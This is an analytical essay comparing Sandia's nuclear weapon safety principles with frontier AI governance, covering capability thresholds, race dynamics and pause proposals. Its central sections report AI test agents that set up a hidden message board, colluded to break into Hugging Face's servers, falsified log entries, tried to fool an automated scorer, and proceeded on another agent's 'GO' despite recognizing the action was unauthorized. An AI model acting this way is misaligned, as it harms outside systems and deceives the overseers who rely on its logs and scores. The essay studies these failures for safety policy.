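Physical tests further undermined the old assumptions. Designers had assumed that soldered joints would come apart in an accident, or that a short circuit would leave the bomb a dud, according to *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011). When Sandia heated circuit boards between 1969 and 1972, the plastic charred and connected circuits that were supposed to stay separate. A simulated electrical fault did similar damage to a board from the new W72 warhead. Sandia had production halted and about five finished units recalled to add fuses.

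Stevens and a colleague agreed to keep probability estimates out of their safety analyses. Stevens wanted an argument he could demonstrate by putting a safety device on a table, stating how it would behave in a fire, and inviting sceptics to prove the claim wrong. Engineers would only have to show that a few parts would behave as claimed, and would no longer have to predict everything a bomb might do in a fire.

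Tom Brumleve, who worked at Sandia's Livermore branch, disagreed. He wanted to collect test data on components and estimate the risk statistically. Stevens himself proposed using probability models to decide which weapons operations most needed money for safety. He accepted rough estimates for ranking risks but objected to treating them as proof that a very rare accident won't happen.

### Strong links and weak links

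By mid-1969 Sandia's safety staff had an alternative to calculating the odds. It combines three principles, which Donnell calls isolation, incompatibility and inoperability:

1. **Isolation.** Designers put the parts that a nuclear detonation requires behind a barrier that keeps out any electricity capable of setting them off. Switches called strong links control the path through the barrier.
2. **Incompatibility.** The strong links stay locked until they receive a unique signal, a pattern that an accident is extremely unlikely to imitate.
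3. **Inoperability.** At least one essential part is a weak link, which fails permanently in a severe accident before the barrier does. After that, the bomb cannot explode even if electricity gets in.

A unique signal has to come from a human decision. It addresses the problem at Goldsboro, where the break-up of an aircraft triggered some of the same steps as a deliberate attack. Some earlier safety devices opened on a simple 28-volt current, which damaged wiring might supply.

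The weak link turns an accident into a race. If isolation fails at time t_s and the weak link fails at time t_w, the bomb is safe as long as:

t_w < t_s

Suppose the barrier holds up to 600°C and the weak link fails at 300°C. A fire hot enough to break the barrier will already have disabled the bomb, so engineers do not need to know how the fire started or how long it burned. Both parts must heat up together, though, because a fire that reached only the barrier could break it before the weak link failed. For this reason the design relies on well-understood properties such as melting points.

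Donnell explains that testing finished weapons cannot replace this approach because destroying them is expensive, no laboratory can reproduce all the harshest conditions, and no number of tests would cover every possible accident.

The government's 2009 rules still included the limits of one in a billion and one in a million, so designers had both a numerical target and a physical method for meeting it. Donnell concedes that parts of a real design always fall short of the perfection implied by "assured safety". The principles also didn't make a bomb safer until the devices were installed in it, which took many years for older bombs.

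### What "Critical" means

AI developers mostly define danger by what a model can do. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" threshold can be released only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

OpenAI rates a model Critical for cyberattacks if it has either of two abilities. One is finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The other is planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. After more tests, it rated Astra Critical on September 1, the first time it had given any model this rating.

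Because of the rating, OpenAI restricted access to the model's most powerful hacking functions and added checks on what users did with it. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that when a check flags an action in ChatGPT, the user may have to review it. If the customer is using Astra through the API, the task stops.

Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers significant help for people with basic technical training who want to make known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel weapons that could do far more damage. To judge whether help is significant, evaluators compare what people could achieve with the model and without it. They cannot ethically let volunteers make a real weapon, so they infer the difference from safer substitutes.

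Walske's standards limited how often an event could happen, while a capability threshold such as "Critical" describes an ability and requires the company to respond. People already knew that a hydrogen bomb could destroy a city, but the developer of a new AI model does not know in advance what it can do. A threshold is useful because it can warn the developer before anyone gets hurt.

It doesn't specify how safe the model must then be. Walske could multiply his limit by the number of warheads and object to the result, but nobody can do the same with "many" hardened systems or "sufficiently" reduced risks. OpenAI also wrote the definitions, ran most of the tests, and decides what is sufficient on the advice of a group of its own leaders.

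### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in shows that a dangerous event can happen without any model officially reaching the top threshold. Two models were involved, and Astra was not one of them. OpenAI had rated one, the publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. The other was an internal research model of similar size that was not meant for release.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a specific software flaw to obtain a hidden piece of text. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

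Many of the 898 tasks may have been impossible, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them. Agents stuck on such tasks began leaving messages for each other in a system that OpenAI used to distribute software, turning it into an unsanctioned message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data.

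The agents divided up the work. One sent hundreds of assignments to others, and some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own results but give the group useful information. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. A company that tests agents one at a time against its capability thresholds may therefore miss a dangerous ability that only the group has.

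Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI learned of the attack about a week later. An internal alert on July 19 started the investigation that traced the attack to OpenAI's own agents.

### Where the investigations differ

On August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report and a summary, and METR and Redwood Research published a joint 91-page report. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on July 7 to 13. OpenAI's account starts in May and continues through its response to the attack.

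The two accounts differ on why the agents attacked. OpenAI's technical report says they were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden text for any task. The agents' written reasoning showed that they expected an automated scorer to read their records and reject answers obtained the wrong way. The investigators inferred that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

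The summary, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), comes closer to this view. It acknowledges that many agents kept attacking after they had the right text, in some cases days later. The further attacks gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how they got their answers.

How to prevent this behavior depends on the agents' motive. If they want answers, a company can hide the answers better, but if they want to fool whatever judges them, they could target any automated check, including a safety monitor. Both investigations found that the agents were trying to deceive the scorer, with little sign that they were trying to deceive people. Evidence about motive is weaker than evidence about actions because it comes largely from what the models wrote. For this reason, Anthropic had to withdraw some of its claims about what its models believed.

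The accounts also differ on whether the agents falsified records. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, though all were small tests of the technique. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors read different logs. But Wijk and colleagues warned that they might have missed subtler changes, so it is only moderately reassuring that they found no large falsification in their sample.

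OpenAI describes the break-in as an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Its own timeline makes this less convincing, because several parts of that combination were not rare, even if the exact combination was. Agents had left notes for each other and reached the internet in May, during training. Training also sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions, and one type of this behaviour became more common during a run that helped produce the research model.

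The independent investigation did not cover whether the break-in was part of a wider pattern. One of the investigators, writing personally on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot", and OpenAI used nearly the same words. They disagree more about how surprising the break-in was than about how serious it was.

The independent investigators could not question the research model, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, although that model had taken part in the attack. They could not rule out that it had misled them, which is a risk whenever a checker shares weaknesses with what it checks.

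### A bomb does not act

Sandia's principles apply poorly to this incident, because an agent can respond to the safeguards around it.

Isolation in a bomb has to survive heat and impact. Unlike a fire, AI agents can look for another route when engineers close the first one. On July 5 and 6, OpenAI removed shared passwords, blocked routes that agents had used and restricted what agents could request from the software system. The cyber tests resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet on July 8.

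A unique signal protects a bomb because an accident cannot easily produce the same signal as an order. The agents had no equally strict way to tell a legitimate instruction from another agent's message. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent paused after recognizing that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorized. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in, although many had recognized in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

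A weak link makes a bomb useless under abnormal conditions. For an agent, an abnormal condition might be an impossible task or a broken tool, and the safe response would be to stop and report the problem. But OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, and that the longer they worked, the more likely they were to join the message board. Persistence also makes an agent valuable on hard tasks, so a developer cannot simply remove it.

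The nearest nuclear equivalent is therefore a person who deliberately misuses a weapon, the case for which Sandia's group gave up on setting a number. The comparison is not exact, because a developer can copy an agent, rerun it and change its training. OpenAI reports that a model can be more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems in ExploitGym under its usual product setup than under the test setup. That is a large improvement, but a ratio does not show how much risk remains, and an agent could still meet a situation the test did not include.

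### Why there is no AI version of an unintended yield

AI can contribute to very different harms, such as a cyberattack, a biological weapon or an AI agent acting against its developer, and no single measurement covers them all. Permission also matters much more than it does with nuclear weapons. The same hacking technique can be a legitimate security test on one computer and a crime on another, so detecting the technique is not enough to show whether anything has gone wrong.

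A developer could still define a narrower event, such as an agent accessing a system that is not on its approved list. The developer could check logs to see whether this had happened, and set a limit on how often it may happen.

Walske's question about units would arise here too. If "tens of thousands" means 20,000 to 90,000 agents, the 700 attackers were between 0.8% and 3.5% of them. But the agents influenced each other, so treating them as 700 independent failures would be misleading. If the unit is the evaluation, there was one large experiment and it led to one attack. A rule would have to state whether it limits the risk per agent, per experiment or per year, since a company could make the same record look much better by its choice of unit.

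The uncertainty of AI risk is a good reason not to borrow Walske's numbers. Physicists know what a nuclear explosion is and what it does to a city, whereas nobody has seen an AI catastrophe and experts cannot agree on how one would happen. This uncertainty is a weaker reason to reject the comparison with nuclear weapons altogether, because Sandia's engineers did not know the probability of an accident either. They made progress by identifying conditions that would prevent an explosion whatever the probability was.

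Another objection is that the risk is too ordinary to be called a nuclear-scale danger. The agents at Hugging Face used passwords that people had left exposed and flaws in common software, as human hackers do. OpenAI's report says that groups of agents do not fundamentally change how computer intrusions work, and it recommends familiar defences such as limited access and strong authentication. Calling the danger nuclear-scale could lead a company to neglect routine security work.

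This objection is right about scale, since nothing in July came close to a nuclear explosion. But OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorization. Ordinary security measures are designed for attackers outside the company, and these attackers were the company's own test subjects. The nuclear research is still useful for understanding how organizations handle a hazard like this.

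### Safety cases in place of physics

Without a physical principle, developers have turned to the safety case, a structured argument that *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces to older safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to developing a model as well as deploying it, so a company would have to explain why a model is safe enough to train, as OpenAI now does.

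Sandia writes a similar document for each weapon design, explaining how the design meets every safety requirement. Designers have to prove that the weapon is safe, and reviewers inside and outside their organization look for flaws in the argument. That argument ultimately rests on facts such as the temperature at which a material melts, while an AI developer has to rely on less certain evidence.

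A developer could argue that its model is unable to cause serious harm. This argument works for weak models, but a Critical rating rules it out for cyberattacks. The developer could also argue that the model would not try to cause harm. That argument depends on tests of behaviour, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently elsewhere.

Or a developer could argue that the model could not get past its safeguards. If OpenAI had written such a case on July 7, before restarting its cyber tests, it could have truthfully listed the routes it had blocked and the passwords it had removed, but the conclusion would have been wrong within a day. The argument would have covered only the routes people knew about, whereas a weak link in a nuclear weapon does not require anyone to list every possible fire.

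Physical disconnection comes closest to Sandia's approach. An agent has far fewer ways out of a computer with no connection to any outside network than out of one that relies on software to block traffic. OpenAI has moved in this direction by training its most advanced models without internet access. Disconnection cannot protect the public from a released agent that must work online, and people can still carry data or model weights out of an isolated system.

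Unlike bomb designers, AI developers can run a test millions of times. By the 3/n rule, three million comparable runs without a break-out would put the upper bound on its probability at about 1 in a million per run. The runs would have to resemble real use and include groups of agents, though, and the result would apply only to that model and setup.

A safety case is therefore a weaker guarantee than a strong link and a weak link, but it can still improve decisions if it commits the company to a specific event to prevent, a unit for measuring the risk, and an observation that would prove the argument wrong. Specifying that observation would have helped on June 27, eleven days before the July attack began to take shape. A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's staff to unusual scanning of its research network, and they traced it to ExploitGym agents using the software system as a message board.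 The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop, a judgment they would not have had to make under a rule that any such discovery ends the run.

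## Speed, commercial competition and outside control

Stopping a test after a warning helps only if someone finds the cause before a new model replaces the one being tested. Strategic Air Command usually had time for this. It kept the Titan II on alert for 24 years, so a lesson from a 1978 leak still applied in 1980. AI developers replace their best models within months, under pressure from rivals, and no government can order all of them to wait.

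### Seven weeks at the top

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score for each AI model. GPT-4 led it for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks, while the Titan II missile was on alert for almost 180 times as long.

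This count overstates the speed of turnover, because customers continue to use a model after a rival overtakes it and a small difference in score can change the lead. The seven-week figure is a better measure of the pressure to release something new than of how long a model stays in service.

Even so, developers have often needed longer than seven weeks to learn from an accident. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice that its agent had broken into the Medicare portal. Anthropic disclosed the January attack by an early Claude Opus 4.6 more than seven months after it happened. By the time a company understands what went wrong, it may be training a different model and have to judge how much of the lesson still applies.

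Faults can go unfixed even in systems with long service lives, as the delay in refitting old bombs showed. Short model lives help because a developer can put a new safeguard into its next model, much as the Air Force accepted safety devices in new weapons while resisting changes to old ones. Speed therefore harms a company's understanding of its accidents more than its ability to fix faults.

Software is also easier to repair than bombs, which the Air Force had to refit one by one. A developer can rerun an incident thousands of times, change a filter for every customer on the same day, or switch a model off. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable for several weeks because of US export controls before access returned.

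However, a company can't withdraw a model whose weights it has published. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. A developer that withdraws a dangerous model may therefore gain only a few months before a model of similar general ability is permanently available to anyone. Epoch AI's estimate is based on general ability, so a particular dangerous skill could spread faster or slower.

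Easy testing and patching offset much of the speed when a developer knows which fault to look for. They help less with a surprise such as the agents' message board, which a developer has to notice and understand before patching it.

### Rivals with and without a common government

The Air Force and the Navy competed for money and missions, but the same government funded both. When the government ended SAC's airborne alert after the crash at Thule, no other US service could take over SAC's missions by keeping its own bombers in the air. But no authority governed both the United States and the Soviet Union, and SAC used their rivalry to justify the flights.

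AI companies face both commercial and international competition. They compete with each other for customers, capital and staff, and Barkett and colleagues write that governments treat AI as a matter of national security and economic survival. A US order to slow down would not bind a Chinese developer. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed US ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

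Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' problem with a standard example from game theory. Suppose two companies each gain 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other gains 0. Each company gains more by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and each gains 1 instead of 3.

A penalty of 2 for racing would make slowing down the better choice whatever the rival did. Against a rival that slowed down, a company would get 2 by racing and 3 by slowing down. Against a rival that raced, it would get −1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. But someone has to be able to detect which companies are racing and impose the penalty.

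The example assumes that slowing down alone does a developer great harm, but the evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI kept its place in the market despite pauses of days or weeks. In November, Anthropic said it had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. Six weeks is most of a typical stay at the top of the index and about a fifth of the average US lead over China.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, to $98.85. The company had recently sold shares to the public at $83. Investors did not obviously object, but one morning's trading is weak evidence, and any lost sales would come later. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* points out that each new capability can help a company justify its next funding round or its infrastructure spending.

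Competition for staff may even favour safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in a practice after a few people mention it. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

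The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but notes that candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices. He also objects that the strategy has Anthropic racing towards more powerful AI at the same time, which leads others to race too. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

### The attempts to slow down together

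An older proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, distinguishes four ways for developers to stop together when a model fails a safety test:

1. Each company pauses voluntarily, under public pressure.
2. Companies agree in advance to pause under certain conditions.
3. They share one auditor, and all of them pause if any company's model fails.
4. The law requires them to test for dangerous capabilities and to pause if they find any.

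Four initiatives in 2026 moved towards some kind of coordination, but none had produced a binding agreement to pause by early December.

| Initiative | What it asks for | What it commits anyone to |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter by AI company employees, July | US support for an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace | Nothing |
| Amodei's first essay, September 12 | Outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among democracies, then coordination with authoritarian governments | Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators, and OpenAI said it would do the same |
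| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 29 | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Six companies signed, with no legal obligation |
| Amodei's second essay, November 30 | A law with five main requirements | Anthropic took several steps that it describes as experiments |

The letter had 1,224 signatures when thezvi reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. An early count based on LinkedIn employee numbers estimated that 9.8% of staff had signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI, and 1.9% at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among the signatories, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter.

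The letter asks for the ability to slow down later and does not call for slowing down now, which made it easy to sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, thought the letter too mild. He argued that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed as much about whether it would collapse. thezvi replied that stronger wording would have attracted fewer signatures. That is probably true, but it also means the signatures do not show how many employees would support an actual slowdown.

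By September some signatories were going further in public. Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A few days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI and because the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a group of agents could do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

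Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, both agreed with the essay. But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. Withholding a release would not have prevented the break-ins at Hugging Face or Medicare, because OpenAI was running the agents itself in both cases.

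The plan's second step has a legal problem because competitors who agree to limit their output may break antitrust law. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination would need government support. He also wants companies to set standards together until laws are passed, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an uncontrolled race is dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. A slowdown can suit whoever is ahead. This is a good reason to let somebody else set the pace, but it does not show that the present pace is safe.

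The White House Accord involved the government but gave it no new powers. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", and NDTV Profit reported that President Trump called it "morally binding". Some of the proposed measures have since happened. Evaluators have begun work at Anthropic, and Amodei welcomed a US hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

Releases did not obviously slow. OpenAI brought out GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's plan, counts four Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and November 18.

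### What a waiting period would do

Amodei's November proposal goes furthest. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarizes the law he wants, which would apply only to frontier developers:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, as well as at release.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release.
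- Every frontier company would have to admit outside evaluators.
- A much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to develop the next one, except for safety work.
- Developers could not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match.

The waiting period is the most specific of these. It would loosen the coupling between one model and the next by giving people time to find any hidden flaws in a new model before it helps build its successor.

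The length of the wait matters a great deal. Suppose a developer finishes a much better model every 120 days. Each model could work on its successor for 106 of those days if the wait were 14 days, but for only 30 if it were 90. Older models could still help during the wait, so the loss of progress would be proportionally smaller than the loss of days.

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version of the waiting period for itself. OpenAI may have taken 54 days to notice the Medicare break-in, which is much longer than 14 days and only just within 60. A waiting period is useful only if people study the model during it.

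Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that some AI safety experts think the plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. Rep. Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have instead proposed a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that the plan depends on an unchecked regulator and that large companies would write the rules to shut out new rivals.

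The proposal is also incomplete because it does not specify values for the thresholds in its last requirement, leaving the future agency to decide what level of safety is sufficient.

### Who can order a company to change

The nuclear forces were under strong formal outside control. Civilian leaders could give the military orders, and the weapons laboratories could offer a second technical opinion. But the airborne alert and the delayed refits showed that civilian leaders often did not use their authority.

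The European Union now has the widest formal powers over AI developers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, require a company to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or recall a model in the European market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation under California's law.

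The EU AI Act's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025, *Catastrophic Liability*). The European Commission's power depends on access to the European market, so it has far less control over a model that an American company trains and uses only internally.

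The US government has already shown that it can keep a model from customers without a special law on frontier AI. It did so with the suspension of the two Anthropic models, and Fortune reports that officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers after finding that it had similar capabilities. But export controls exist mainly to keep technology from foreign rivals, so they are a poor tool for deciding whether a model is safe to train at home.

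State laws mostly require disclosure. The Decoder lists Illinois's SB 315 with the California and New York measures as transparency bills that Anthropic supported. Disclosure can alert a state to a danger but does not by itself let the state stop a model. In June, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency was no longer enough. He wanted mandatory outside tests and an agency that could block a model, much as the FAA can refuse to certify an aircraft.

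In September, New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) called the summer's incidents a "warning shot". Amodei says any federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to require more.

Courts may also be able to hold a developer to a standard that isn't in any statute. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs lacked one, but the court still found the owner negligent because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo it could save. By the same reasoning, a developer might not escape liability for an unsealed test environment by showing that its competitors also had unsealed ones. But a court can act only after somebody has been harmed, which limits its use against a catastrophe.

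### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators come closest to the second opinion that Sandia gave on nuclear weapons. They have access similar to an employee's, and their job is to check whether a company follows its own safety rules, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's arrangement is meant to be permanent.

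This kind of access addresses a weakness in outside testing. An auditor who sees only a finished model cannot tell if the company stopped checking its training environments properly, but someone who works alongside the staff might hear about it the same week.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can go wrong when inspectors are too close to the company they inspect. Boeing's own staff largely certified the plane. Barkett and colleagues describe how Boeing expanded the authority of a flight control system that depended on a single sensor, while each change was found acceptable when assessed. FAA managers also overruled their own engineers who raised concerns about the certification. Embedded evaluators are an improvement because they work for an outside organization, but they still depend on the AI developer for access.

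Sandia had a similar problem, because it depended on orders from the military it would have had to criticize. An evaluator who hopes the company will renew an agreement has the same reason to soften criticism. Barkett and colleagues recommend evaluators with guaranteed access, independent funding and the power to publish. Their model is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of the FAA and the industry and publishes its findings in full. Anthropic's voluntary arrangement does not guarantee access at any other company, so Amodei now wants a law to require it.

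### Panda on what to borrow from the nuclear age

On February 10, 2026, the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank founded by Manhattan Project scientists, brought together more than 60 specialists to discuss AI and nuclear risk. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for controls on AI, was its partner and funder. The resulting report, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), calls the comparison between the two technologies "informative and incomplete".

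Participants thought the biggest difference between nuclear weapons and AI was who builds them. The US government directed the development of nuclear weapons and still controls them, whereas private companies lead and fund AI research. Several participants therefore disliked Washington's habit of calling for a "Manhattan Project" for AI. The government can't rely on secrecy and direct control when it isn't the main builder. They also doubted that anyone could create an AI version of the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, and favoured smaller steps such as shared testing practices and limited agreements.

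Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote a paper for the participants to read beforehand. Much of it explains why the methods used to control nuclear material do not work for AI. Only a few materials can fuel a bomb, so international inspectors can specify in advance what quantity would be significant and then account for it. Computing power has no such clear threshold, because how dangerous an AI model becomes also depends on its data, training methods and design. Governments have always controlled the nuclear material in weapons programmes, whereas private firms around the world make and sell the chips used for AI.

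Panda also warns that AI may never have a "Hiroshima moment" that makes its power obvious to everyone. In 1949 air filters on US aircraft picked up radioactive traces of the first Soviet nuclear test, yet President Truman still seemed to doubt for years that the Soviets had the bomb. According to an earlier Modern War Institute article that Panda draws on, there will probably be no equivalent of those filters to show that a rival has built a superintelligent system. This is a serious problem for an international slowdown, because a government cannot detect another country's secret advance from outside, even though evaluators can watch a company that lets them in.

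Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries that agreed to go without nuclear weapons got access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament. Panda thinks a similar bargain over AI would be very hard to find. Countries without frontier developers would have to gain enough from it to accept limits designed by the leading countries.

Panda is more positive about two organizational lessons. The military screens people who work with nuclear weapons for reliability, and he thinks the principle is sound for sensitive uses of AI, despite lapses in the military's programme. He also attributes the most dangerous moments of the Cold War largely to misperception, poor communication, bad incentives and organizational failures, and concludes that technical work on alignment will not be enough. This view agrees with Sagan's, but Panda states it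 briefly and offers no new evidence. He cautions that experts still disagree about what the nuclear age taught.

### If the military could not do it

People who read Sagan's research often draw a pessimistic conclusion about AI companies:

1. The nuclear forces had money, discipline, isolation from civilian life and leaders who feared an accidental war.
2. They still had the failures that Sagan found.
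3. AI companies have fewer of these advantages.
4. AI companies will therefore do worse.

The second premise is well supported. The third is only partly true, because AI companies do not lack money. The Federation of American Scientists puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at less than $50 billion and investment in AI data centres at more than $400 billion. But most of the data-centre money pays for computing power, and a rich company can still spend too little on safety.

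The conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that these advantages reduce the number of failures. Sagan's evidence shows that they did not prevent failures, and some may have made matters worse. Isolation and loyalty to the unit made it easier for someone at Malmstrom to alter the evidence before investigators arrived. If isolation helped cause the problem, a company is better off without it.

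AI companies also have some protections that SAC lacked. Their staff criticize the industry in public, as Pachocki did, which would have been unthinkable for a senior officer at SAC. This freedom has limits. The July letter was mild and two large employers supported it, yet 267 of the 1,134 people (24%) on a copy of its signature list saved by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, had signed anonymously. The Hill reports that 13 current and former employees of AI companies complained in 2024 that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns outside the company.

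Unhappy staff can also leave an AI company. An airman could not resign in the middle of his enlistment, but an AI researcher can move to a competitor or warn the public, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic in September. However, resignations can weaken a company's internal opposition. If 20 of 100 researchers are seriously worried and 10 of them leave, the worried share falls from 20% to 11%.

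Developers also study their own risks in public. Anthropic published a correction to its account of its models' break-ins, and OpenAI let outside investigators write about its worst accident. SAC never did anything similar. But the companies still choose much of what they reveal. According to a Reuters report carried by Prothom Alo, OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website and used it as a message board, and OpenAI officials kept the incident quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face break-in.

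The military's failures show that money, discipline and good intentions are not enough to prevent accidents, but they do not prove that AI companies will do worse. A company that relies instead on openness needs evidence that criticism changes its decisions. The pessimists are right, however, that nobody can order every company building frontier AI to stop a dangerous practice, whereas the United States could end SAC's airborne alert the day after a crash.
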